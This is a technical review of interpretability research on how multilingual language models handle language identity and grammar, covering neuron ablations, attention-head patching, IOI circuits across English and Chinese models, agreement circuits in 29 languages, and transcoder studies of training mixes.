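Language-selective neurons are necessary in groups of hundreds or thousands, mainly for predicting and writing text. Llama 3.1 loses most of its ability to predict Spanish when several hundred Spanish neurons are set to values typical of other languages, but the same treatment lowers average reading accuracy across languages only modestly. It is doubtful that English neurons are necessary, because the strongest result comes from forcing quiet neurons to become active.

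Removing neurons separates some languages more fully than others. The newer ablations come close to separating each of Vietnamese and Indonesian from the other languages tested, and do the same for Chinese when Japanese is not among them. In Llama 3.1, Chinese and Japanese mostly share their neurons. French and Spanish were not well separated in LLaMA-2 but were in Llama 3.1, where neurons were selected and ablated differently, so it's unclear whether the models or the methods explain the difference.

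The only tests on BLOOM are the older ones, which switched off neurons selected by their activation and then measured perplexity. None of these studies removed neurons from mGPT.

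## Attention heads that carry language identity

To continue a French text that breaks off after a comma, a model has to get information about the language from earlier words. Only attention heads can move that information, because neurons process each token separately.

At token t, a head gives each token s, up to and including t itself, a weight a_ts. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head uses them to average a short list of numbers v_s from each token, called its value. A matrix W_O then converts the average into the numbers that the layer adds to the hidden state:

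output at t = W_O × (a_t1 v_1 + … + a_tt v_t)

An attention head can carry language identity without being selective for any one language. This would happen if the value of every French token were the sum of the same language offset u and a word-specific part. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the head's output would contain the whole of u whichever words it attended to, while the word-specific parts would partly cancel out. On Hindi text, the same head would carry the Hindi offset. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes other heads that copy the meaning of whole words in a language-independent form.

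Ablating a head shows whether the model depends on it, but not what information it carries. Removing a head that joins fragments of French words would raise the loss on French, as would removing one that carries language identity. Activation patching is more informative. It copies a head's output from a run on a French prompt into a run on an English prompt. If this makes a French continuation more likely, the head carries something about the language.

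### Removing one head and nothing else

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, to show that head ablation is easy to get wrong. The output matrix, W_O, mixes the heads' outputs, so code that zeroes one head's slice after this step removes a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared it with a correct ablation on a task where GPT-2 had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. The two versions' scores for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap.

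With the correct method, removing one of the top five heads raised the loss on new examples by an average of 0.41 nats, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But these heads also mattered for arithmetic, and a larger rerun gave no good evidence that they were specific to copying. Huang did not test languages, but studies that do also need to check whether the heads they identify matter for other tasks.

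### Heads that a language needs

In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) looked for sets of language heads in XLM-R, before researchers looked for individual ones in text generators. They fine-tuned the model on a classification task, then repeatedly removed the least important 10% of heads for one language until performance fell to 95% of its original level. The remaining heads formed that language's subnetwork. Depending on the language and task, they could remove 42 to 84 of the 144 heads.

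These subnetworks overlapped heavily. On XNLI, the English one contained every head in the German and Russian ones. To measure specialisation, Choenni and colleagues estimated which training examples had most influenced each prediction. Using a language's own subnetwork usually raised that language's share of the 100 most influential examples, by 1 to 8 percentage points. Random subnetworks, which they tried only for German, did not raise the share.

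When the model was trained with a random set of heads assigned to each language, 97% of the most influential examples for English were in English, but average accuracy on a yes-or-no paraphrase task was only about 56%. Training can evidently force heads to specialise, but the languages then learn less from one another.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, scored individual heads in Aya-23-8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Their method multiplies each head's output by a number m, which is normally 1, and measures how the loss on text in one language changes with m. If the slope is negative, turning the head down makes the model worse. A head's score, called LAHIS, is

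LAHIS = average over texts of |m × ∂loss/∂m| × 1[∂loss/∂m < 0]

where the last factor is 1 if the slope is negative and 0 otherwise. One forward and one backward pass over the text give the scores of all heads at once, which saves ablating Aya's 1,024 heads one by one.

The score ignores texts on which the head does harm. A head with a slope of −0.1 on half the texts and +0.1 on the other half has no net effect, but it scores 0.05. The slope also measures the effect of a small change in the head's output, not the effect of removing it. The ablations that followed provide stronger evidence.

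Liu and colleagues called a head "language-general" if it ranked near the top for every language they tested. About 1% of heads in Aya and 5% in Llama qualified, but these figures aren't comparable because the cutoff was the top 4% in Aya and the top 19% in Llama. Removing these heads lowered the average score for news summaries, which measures similarity to a reference summary, from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Removing random heads changed the averages by less than a point.

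The "language-specific" heads were the top 2% for a language after excluding the general heads, or about 20 heads in Aya and Mistral and 14 in Llama. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for English and for the worst-affected language in each model.

| | Intact | Random heads removed | Language's own heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
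| Llama, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Llama, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

English rose by the smallest proportion in all three models, and it also had the fewest neurons on LAPE's lists. For almost every language, removing its own heads did the most damage, so the heads are necessary and partly separable. But calling them "specific" overstates the contrast, because a head that ranked highly for nine of Aya's ten languages would qualify. Chen and colleagues' word "exclusive" overstates it for neurons too.

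Most of the high-scoring heads are in the lower layers, where they may do something other than carry language identity, such as assembling words from fragments. Liu and colleagues also gave the models two conflicting statements about a person's job, each in a different language, then asked about the job in English. Strengthening one language's heads or removing the other's made the models about 10 percentage points more likely to answer according to the statement in the first language. So these heads affect which text the models draw on, even when the answer is in English.

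The other experiment tested Mistral's tendency to summarise non-English news articles in English. After Liu and colleagues removed 1% to 5% of heads, chosen for their importance to English, all the summaries were in the right language, up from 35% for Vietnamese and 67% for Spanish. They don't report a comparison with removing random heads in this experiment. A damaged model that only copied sentences from the article would also produce text in the right language.

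Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off each attention head in the last 12 layers of a compressed version of Cohere's Aya-23-8B, one at a time. With each head off, the model answered the same 500 questions in English and in Hindi, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the answers. The paper lists 31 heads as English-specific, a larger number as Hindi-specific, many as affecting both languages, and only 12 as affecting neither.

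Very few heads had no effect, which suggests that the experiment counted any change in the score, even one answer in 500. Small disturbances can easily flip a few borderline answers, and some answers changed from wrong to right. The lists are poor evidence of specialisation without a threshold for chance or a repeat on other questions. The experiment also skipped the lower layers, where Liu and colleagues found most of the important heads in the same model.

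### Heads that set the output language

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, separated the choice of language from the preservation of meaning. They gave models five example translations and a new sentence, without saying what the task was. They then spoiled the examples in one of two ways:

- They translated the examples correctly but into a mixture of languages, so the model could no longer tell which language to write.
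- They replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language, so the model could no longer tell that it should preserve the meaning.

For each head, they took its average output on intact prompts, inserted it into a run on a spoiled prompt, and measured how much the probability of the correct next token recovered. They called heads that raised that probability on the mixed-language prompts "language heads" and those that did so on the unrelated sentences "translation heads".

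In Google's Gemma 3 12B, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 translation directions. The top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a small overlap, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.13. Each list shared about 23% of its heads with the other, well above the 5% expected by chance.

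The same heads serve French, Hindi and Swahili, but their output changes with the language. The top language head's average outputs were similar for translation directions with the same target language and mostly unrelated otherwise. In Gemma 3 4B, converting these outputs into vocabulary tokens gave *French* and *Québec* for French, and *Tanzania* and *Kenya* for Swahili. These results would be expected from a head that copies a language offset.

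Lasnier and colleagues then removed 1% of each kind of head from Gemma 3 12B, this time specifying the target language. Without its language heads, the model could no longer translate out of English and switched between several languages within a sentence. Removing the translation heads instead often made it repeat the source or translate badly. When translating into English, the model kept writing English whichever heads were removed, and removing the translation heads did more damage. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that English is the default output and that the language heads override it.

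Adding the average outputs of 1% of each kind of head also made the model translate without examples or instructions, about as well as it did with instructions. Adding the outputs of only one kind did not work. Translation heads' outputs from one language pair also worked for other pairs, except when the target was Wolof, which the model writes poorly.

A model's default language need not be English. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models trained on a large amount of French. They compared English passages with the same passages in French, German, Italian or Spanish, and patched each head to see which ones made a continuation in that language more likely. At most ten heads stood out in each of the three model sizes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, any two languages shared five to eight of their top ten heads.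 Removing some of these heads made the models worse at continuing German text, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is a default for Gaperon.

### How concentrated is the effect?

The number of heads that matter seems to range from a handful to more than half of the heads in the model, but the studies removed different numbers of heads and measured different things.

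| Model | Heads removed | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (Choenni and colleagues) | 29–58% | Classifying text | About 95% of performance kept |
| Aya, Llama 3.2, Mistral (Liu and colleagues) | 2% | Predicting Wikipedia text | Perplexity up 13–117% |
| Aya (Naufil) | One at a time | Answering questions | Some answers change |
| Gemma 3 12B (Lasnier and colleagues) | 1% | Translating out of English | Target language lost |

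As with the neuron ablations, the task explains much of this. XLM-R only had to pick a label, so it could do without a head that carries the output language. In ordinary French text, most words come right after a recognisable French word, so information from further back matters less. The first word of a translation into French has no French word just before it. If removing a head raises the loss by 5 nats on the first word of a 100-word answer and doesn't affect the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.05 nats per word. Perplexity over long passages would therefore barely change, even if the head decides the language of the whole answer.

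Even switching from translating sentences to translating single words can change the list. Earlier research had ranked heads in LLaMA-2 7B by their importance for translating single English words into Chinese. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues tested the same model and found that four of the top five heads in that ranking were language heads, but the top head had almost no effect.

Patching can also make control of the output language look more concentrated than ablation does. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examined models that describe pictures, using questions about coloured shapes in several languages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the outputs of 16 heads with those from a run in another language changed the language of the answer 93% of the time. Setting the same heads to zero turned only 54% of German and French answers into English, and no Chinese ones. The heads are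 enough to switch the language, but other parts of the model can often maintain it without them. The replacement acted mostly through neurons in late layers. With the feed-forward parts of layers 33 to 35 held fixed, it changed the language only 10.5% of the time.

Of GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM, only mGPT has been part of a comparison like this, and the evidence is indirect. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patched heads during translation to find those that control word order, such as whether the adjective precedes the noun. One head stood out in each of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. In mGPT 1.3B, the effect was spread over several heads, and the strongest of them also shifted the output language.

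The paper takes this as a sign that mGPT's mechanism is more distributed, but the result may instead come from how the paper measures each head's effect. It divides the probability of a word after patching one head by the average over all heads in the layer, so every head scores close to 1 if patching hardly changes the probability. This may have happened in mGPT, where patching a whole layer raised the probability of a word with the new order but the old language and meaning by at most 0.02, compared with about 0.1 in the other two models.

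Large ablations can hide the effect of heads on language by damaging other abilities. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked for heads that help turn a model's internal representations into words of a particular language. Masking them made performance collapse even on English tasks. Once 50 heads were masked, most errors came from failing to retrieve the information needed for the answer, which largely hid any effect on the language. A fair comparison between models would remove heads in small steps, rank them by the same method, and record the language of the first word separately from the quality of the answer.

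## Circuits compared between English-only, Chinese-only and multilingual models

The experiments so far mostly scored heads and neurons one at a time. But a head could score highly on both English and Chinese text and still perform a different function in each. To compare these functions, researchers trace a circuit by finding the components that carry out a task together and what each one passes to the next.

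Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, traced circuits in GPT-2 small, BLOOM 560M and a distilled version of the Chinese model CPM (a smaller model trained to imitate the original). The distilled CPM has the same architecture and number of parameters as GPT-2 small, so the two differ mainly in what they learned from.

### Finding the other name

The main task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a snack to" and should continue with "Mary". The Chinese prompt is 当玛丽和约翰去商店,约翰把小吃给了, and the correct continuation is 玛丽 (Mǎlì, "Mary"). The marker 把 moves the snack in front of the verb, so the recipient comes last, as in English. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate the names and 15 sentence templates, and native speakers checked the results.

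Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The circuit they found works roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads give most of their weight to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads do the same job by a longer route, with help from heads that copy information from each token to the next.
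2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads pick up this record and pass it to the name movers, which then give less weight to "John". ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence.)
3. The name movers give most of their weight to the remaining name and raise its score.

The circuit also contains "negative name movers", which lower the score of the name they attend to, and "backup name movers", which take over the copying if researchers ablate the regular name movers.

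### Path patching step by step

Ablating a head affects everything after it, so ablation can't show whether head A acts on the output directly or by way of head B. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one connection at a time. It requires a second prompt that has the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a snack to". To test the connection from A to B, they

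1. ran both prompts and recorded the output of every head;
2. ran the Mary-and-John prompt again, giving A its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its recorded output;
3. recorded the input that B would receive in this run;
4. ran the Mary-and-John prompt once more, changing only B's input to the recorded one and letting everything after B respond;
5. measured how far the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John" had fallen.

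Because step 2 holds the other heads fixed, a change in A can reach B only directly or through the feed-forward layers. A large fall in step 5 means that the connection matters. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the final scores in place of B to find the name movers, then found the heads that feed the name movers, and so on.

They also separated two kinds of information that the S-inhibition heads send: which name occurred twice, and where it first stood. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences that had other names in the same positions, the score difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the name but reversed the positions, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The position signal matters for comparing languages because a position in a sentence is not specific to English or Chinese.

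The circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the original score difference when every other head is fixed at its average output. But it isn't a complete account of how GPT-2 does the task. Ablating all three main name mover heads lowers the difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over their role. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

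### The same heads in BLOOM

All three models can do the task, though CPM is clearly the weakest. The first column of figures shows how often the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, and the second shows how often it ranks the right name first out of the whole vocabulary.

| | Prefers the right name | Right name is top choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, English | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| CPM, Chinese | 84.5% | 57.5% |
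| BLOOM 560M, English | 100% | 96% |
| BLOOM 560M, Chinese | 95% | 93% |

Zhang and colleagues first compared English and Chinese inside BLOOM using information flow routes, a method that estimates how much each head contributes to the hidden state without needing a second prompt. They ran 50 sentences in each language and counted how often each head's contribution passed a threshold. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense, and found a correlation of 0.48.

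The control shows that much of the 0.72 correlation comes from heads that are active regardless of the task. But the control somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the past-tense sentences contain no names and have a different structure. Another English task with two names in each sentence would be a fairer comparison. We also can't tell whether 0.72 is close to the maximum without comparing English IOI with itself on new templates.

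Path patching identified 38 heads in BLOOM across the two languages. Most serve both languages, and the 38 heads fall into the same groups as in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues also checked that the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads behave as expected on sequences of random tokens. They found a circuit of the same kind in a second small multilingual model, Qwen2 0.5B. They did not report how much of either model's performance its circuit preserves by itself, so these circuits are less well tested than the original one.

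### Two models with no language in common

The table lists the heads that path patching found in the two single-language models. The number before the dot is the layer, counted from zero. The GPT-2 heads are the ones in Wang and colleagues' original circuit.

| Role | GPT-2 small (English) | CPM (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 |
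| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.0 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none found |
| Copy suppression | not listed | 11.2 |

The circuits match in the roles their heads play and in the order of those roles through the layers. Both lists contain head 5.5, but this isn't evidence of a match, because head numbers within a layer are arbitrary and a model would work identically if two heads in the same layer swapped places. CPM's circuit has fewer heads. When Zhang and colleagues ablated its one S-inhibition head, the name movers stopped preferring "Mary" and copied both names, as expected if the head does what its name suggests.

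The circuits seem to differ in only one role, shown in the last two rows. GPT-2's negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. CPM instead has a "copy suppression" head, which lowers the score of the repeated name, "John", and takes its information directly from the duplicate-token heads.

This difference may be smaller than it looks. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has appeared before in the text, the head finds that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. In IOI sentences, the earlier layers of GPT-2 predict "Mary", so the head lowers the score of "Mary".

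The Chinese head could also be suppressing whichever name the earlier layers favour. CPM gets the name wrong more often, so its earlier layers may favour "John" more often, and the head would then lower the score for "John". Measuring head 11.2's effect on sentences where CPM's earlier layers clearly favour "Mary" would test this.

### Does the overlap come from transfer?

GPT-2 and CPM were trained separately, so neither could have got its circuit from the other. Each probably saw a little of the other's language, since web text is rarely all in one language, but hardly enough to explain the similarity between their circuits. Overlap between English and Chinese inside BLOOM therefore need not mean that BLOOM learned the skill from English and transferred it to Chinese. Text in either language could have produced this kind of circuit by itself.

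That explains why BLOOM has the same kind of circuit for both languages but not why it uses the same heads, since two separately learned circuits could occupy different ones. If the English and Chinese circuits each used 30 of BLOOM's 384 heads at random, they would share only two or three. They share most of their heads, so text in both languages must have shaped the same heads during training.

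Even so, this wouldn't show that English text made BLOOM any better at Chinese. Testing that would require training the same model with and without English and comparing how soon the Chinese circuit appears. The next section covers experiments on GPT-2 models retrained on several languages, which come closer to this test.

Models can also converge easily on IOI because the circuit hardly needs syntax, although Zhang and colleagues describe the task as a syntactic process that the two languages share. The circuit's early heads find repeated tokens even in random sequences, and much of the information they pass on is about position. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John hands over the milk, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A model that tracked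 who was giving something to whom would not make this mistake so easily. The circuit mostly picks out the name that has occurred only once, which is useful in any language that repeats names.

Even the attention heads that copy text are not always shared across languages. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* studied retrieval heads, which find a requested fact in a long text and copy it. In Qwen2.5 7B, 57.6% of these heads served all five languages tested and 13.3% served only one. In the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, the figures were 41.5% and 25.9%.

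### A verb ending that only English needs

Zhang and colleagues' second task requires a change of verb form in English but not in Chinese. The English prompt is "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", and the correct continuation is "walked". Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, so the correct continuation of the translated prompt is the verb already in it.

They ran this task on Qwen2 0.5B because BLOOM ranked the right verb first only 13% of the time in the Chinese version. Qwen also did poorly in Chinese, at 26%, compared with 58% in English. In English, Qwen preferred the past form to the present form 97% of the time.

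The heads fall into two groups. Three heads in layer 21 raise the scores of all forms of the verb and of similar words. The model needs these copy heads for both languages, since ablating them pushed the correct past-tense verb in English down the ranking by an average of 142 places and the Chinese verbs by 202.

Two heads in layer 19 favour past-tense words in general, such as *was* and *were*. At least one of them is often active in English and rarely in Chinese. Ablating the pair left the correct English verb's rank about the same, but the present-tense form rose by 83 places on average, so the heads seem to suppress the wrong form. They also raise the scores of Chinese verbs with the suffix 了 (*le*), which marks a completed action, so they aren't purely English.

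The clearest difference came from the feed-forward parts of the last four layers. Setting these to zero cut the model's preference for the right English form from 97% to 47%, about chance level. The right form was its top choice for 18% of the 62 verbs, down from 58%, a loss of 25 verbs. In Chinese, the same ablation reduced the number of correct top choices by only one, to 24% of the verbs. Without these layers, the model still produced *visit*, *visits* and Chinese words for "visit", but it produced *visited* less often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the heads supply the verb in both languages and the late feed-forward layers add the ending in English only.

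These layers matter for English but not for Chinese on this task, but that doesn't show that they are specific to English. The Chinese task only requires the model to repeat a verb, while the English task requires it to change the verb's form. The ablation may therefore separate copying from inflecting rather than one language from the other. Two further tests would help. If the layers handle inflection, ablating them should do little harm on "Now I walk. Today I also", where the model only has to repeat the verb, and should harm Spanish past tenses as much as English ones.

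Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover one pair of languages and a few phenomena. Their multilingual models are also small, with about half a billion parameters each. English and Chinese share hardly any words or characters, so it is more striking that the same heads handle IOI in both. But with only two languages, any difference between them could come from script, vocabulary or training data as easily as from grammar.

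### Agreement in 29 languages

Subject–verb agreement allows a broader test, because some languages change the verb for almost every pronoun and others never do. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, compared English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. In both languages, one attention head writes a signal for singular or plural into the last token's hidden state, and a small set of neurons in the final feed-forward layers responds to it. The signal has the same direction in both languages, and by intervening with the English direction, they could switch the model's Spanish verbs between singular and plural.

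*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models from five families: BLOOM 7.1B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA-2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes to match the subject. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it does not, and in English it does so only after *he*, *she*, *it* or a singular noun.

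The prompts resemble a grammar drill. For the Spanish verb *meter* ("to put"), the model reads "Conjugación del verbo meter en presente: Tú met" and should add *es*. If the pronoun is *Yo* ("I") instead of *Tú* ("you"), it should add *o*. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token alone, and only prompts that the model got right. They then copied each head's output from the *Tú* run into the *Yo* run, one head at a time. If Δ is the score for *es* minus the score for *o*, the head's effect is

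recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_Yo) / (Δ_Tú − Δ_Yo)

Suppose Δ is 4 after *Tú* and −3 after *Yo*. If patching one head raises Δ from −3 to −1.6, that head's recovery is 1.4 / 7, or 0.2.

Repeating this for every head gives a map of where agreement happens in the model. Gidi and colleagues correlated the maps for each pair of languages within a model. Among languages that conjugate, the average correlation was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which two pronouns they contrasted. Some languages that are not closely related also had similar maps, but the correlations varied widely (standard deviation 0.32), so the maps for some pairs must have very little in common.

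This measure doesn't work for Swedish, where both pronouns take the same verb form and Δ has no meaning. For comparisons with such languages, Gidi and colleagues instead measured how much patching raised the score of the correct token. In every model family, the maps of two languages that conjugate were more similar than the maps of a language that conjugates and one that doesn't. English fell in between. In all six models, its map was closer to those of the conjugating languages when the English verb takes an *-s* than when it does not, with the largest shifts in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM. Language family can't explain the split, because Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which don't conjugate, are Germanic, as are German and Icelandic, which do.

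Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuitry when languages require the same grammatical operation, but noise could produce much of the same pattern. In Swedish, the correct token is the same before and after patching, so its score may hardly move. The map would then consist mostly of chance variation and correlate poorly with any other map, including those of other languages that don't conjugate. Gidi and colleagues did find low similarity within that group. They treat it as evidence that the measure isn't picking up some general prediction pattern, but noise would also produce low similarity. The same problem would affect English verbs without an *-s* but not those with one.

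Splitting each language's prompts in half and correlating the two resulting maps would be a simple check. If the two Swedish maps matched each other well but matched the Spanish maps badly, the difference between the languages would be real. The heads' attention patterns offer some independent support for a difference. The top 20 heads put 29% of their attention weight on the pronoun in languages that conjugate verbs and 18% in those that don't. But noisy maps for the second group could also explain the lower figure, because some of its top heads would then have been selected by chance and would put less weight on the pronoun.

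The correlations also ignore whether a head helps or hinders the correct form, so a head that promotes it in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish would count as a match. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) tracked whether heads helped or hindered translation in a Llama and an Aya model. The most influential heads were largely the same for all language pairs, and the direction of each head's effect was nearly always the same.

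Model size had no consistent effect on the similarity between languages. In BLOOM 1.7B, the similarity tended to rise during training, which would fit languages coming to share more heads. But early checkpoints probably give noisier maps, which alone would lower the correlations.

Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads. If a model adds each language's endings in the late feed-forward layers, as Qwen2 0.5B seems to do for English, their method would find shared heads but miss that the final step is separate for each language.

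### Shared features for plural, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammar in learned features instead of heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

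Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current token. Nearly all the f values are zero for any one token. For example, one feature might be active only on plural nouns.

They did this at the middle layer of the English-centric Llama 3 8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as plural number in French, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from the hidden states of a sentence. They then used gradients to estimate and list the 32 features that influenced each classifier most. Lists for the same concept in different languages overlapped by up to 50%, and one feature was on the list for all 15 languages that mark gender. Lists for different concepts overlapped by only 14% on average, but those for masculine and singular, which languages often mark with a single ending, overlapped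 by 41%.

The ablations tested whether the classifiers depend on these shared features. Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it appeared on the lists of at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual features in Llama 3 lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop.

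The overlap was about as large in Llama 3 as in Aya. Shared grammatical features evidently do not require a balanced training mix, at least in a model trained on as much text as Llama 3.

Two choices in the method make sharing easier to find. The autoencoders were trained on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so a feature used only for Turkish may be missing from their dictionary. They still reproduce other languages fairly well. Replacing Llama 3's hidden states with the autoencoders' approximation keeps 93% of the model's predictive performance in English, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese, relative to removing the hidden states altogether. But the loss is largest in the languages where language-specific features would be most likely. The threshold of two languages is also low, since a feature used only for French and Spanish passes it.

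The ablations also measure a feature's effect on a classifier, and Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect there had little effect on the model's output. They therefore tried changing translations between English, French, German and Turkish by setting a single feature far above its usual range. This often changed present tense to past, or singular to plural, and usually left other grammatical properties unchanged. For some concepts one feature was not enough, and some attempts produced gibberish. The strength of the intervention also needed tuning for each concept and language, which suggests that languages that share a feature don't all depend on it to the same degree.

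## How the training mix changes specialisation

Released models such as BLOOM and LLaMA-2 differ in many ways besides how much English they were trained on. To isolate the effect of the training mix, researchers have to train several models that differ only in their mix, which few groups can afford unless the models are small.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained nine such models on mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four have GPT-2's design, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. Four have 4 layers and were trained on translations of TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. Within each group, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The ninth model, which also has 12 layers,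 was trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

Each 12-layer model trained on about 3.55 billion tokens. Arabic therefore had 710 million tokens in the balanced model and 89 million in the one with 90% English. All nine models used the same tokeniser, which Harrasse and colleagues had built from equal amounts of text in the five languages.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

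The sparse autoencoders that Brinkmann and colleagues used split a hidden state into features. A transcoder instead imitates a computation. It takes the input to a layer's feed-forward part and predicts the output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active on any token. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer also help predict the outputs of all later layers:

z_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

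m̂_k = c_k + D_1→k z_1 + … + D_k→k z_k

Here h_ℓ is the input to the feed-forward part of layer ℓ, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. z_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and m̂_k is the predicted output at layer k. The matrix D_ℓ→k contains what each feature of layer ℓ adds to m̂_k. Training reduces the prediction error while penalising active features. An idea that the model carries through six layers can then appear as one feature instead of six copies.

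For the 12-layer models, each transcoder has 24,576 features per layer and about 1.5 billion parameters, eight times as many as the model it is trained to approximate. The match is still only partial, and Harrasse and colleagues stopped training once the transcoders explained more than 70% of the variation in the feed-forward outputs.

An attribution graph shows how the active features produce the answer to one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on them, and the possible next tokens. To calculate the links, the method holds the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. One feature then affects another only through multiplication and addition. The effect of feature A on feature B equals A's activation multiplied by the match between what A adds and what B responds to. If A's activation is 2 and the match is 0.5, A adds 1 to B's input.

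Harrasse and colleagues kept the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the answer, then manually grouped those with similar roles. They checked the groups by strengthening or weakening them.

### Specific, shared, then specific again

The multilingual score of a feature, like LAPE, is based on entropy. For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues took the 100 short text sequences on which it was most active and counted how many were in each of the five languages. The score is the entropy of the five shares divided by ln 5, the highest possible entropy. A feature with 20 sequences in each language scores 1, and one with 80 in French and 5 in each of the others scores 0.48. A layer's score is the average over its features, with more weight given to those that are active more often.

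In the 12-layer models, the score is low in the first layers, rises steeply towards the middle and falls again near the output. The curve has this shape whether English makes up 20% or 90% of the training text, and also in the model trained without English, where it peaks at layers 5 and 6. A model evidently doesn't need English, or any other dominant language, to develop features that several languages share.

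Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property". Their main models all have the same architecture, so comparing them can't reveal the effect of changing it, although Llama 3.2 1B has a similar curve apart from a jump in its last layer. The pattern is missing from the 4-layer models, where all layers have similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that these models are too small, but these models were also trained on different text, so depth may not be the reason.

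The low scores near the input are less informative than those near the output because most first-layer activity comes from features that respond to a single token. A feature for *maison* counts as French, but any model with separate tokens for *maison* and *house* is likely to have such a feature.

Training on a larger share of English lowered the loss on English and slightly raised it on some other languages. Performance on Arabic fell only modestly, even though the 90% English model was trained on an eighth as much Arabic text as the balanced one. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the models transfer what they learn between languages. Training a model on only the 89 million tokens of Arabic used in the 90% model would test that.

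Some individual circuits also change with the mix. Given the prompt *The opposite of "men" is "*, the models use a group of features related to men and women. For the Arabic version of the prompt, this group is missing in the 90% English model and appears once English falls to 50%. Circuits for prepositions, such as the *of* after "It was a piece", stay mostly language-specific in every mix.

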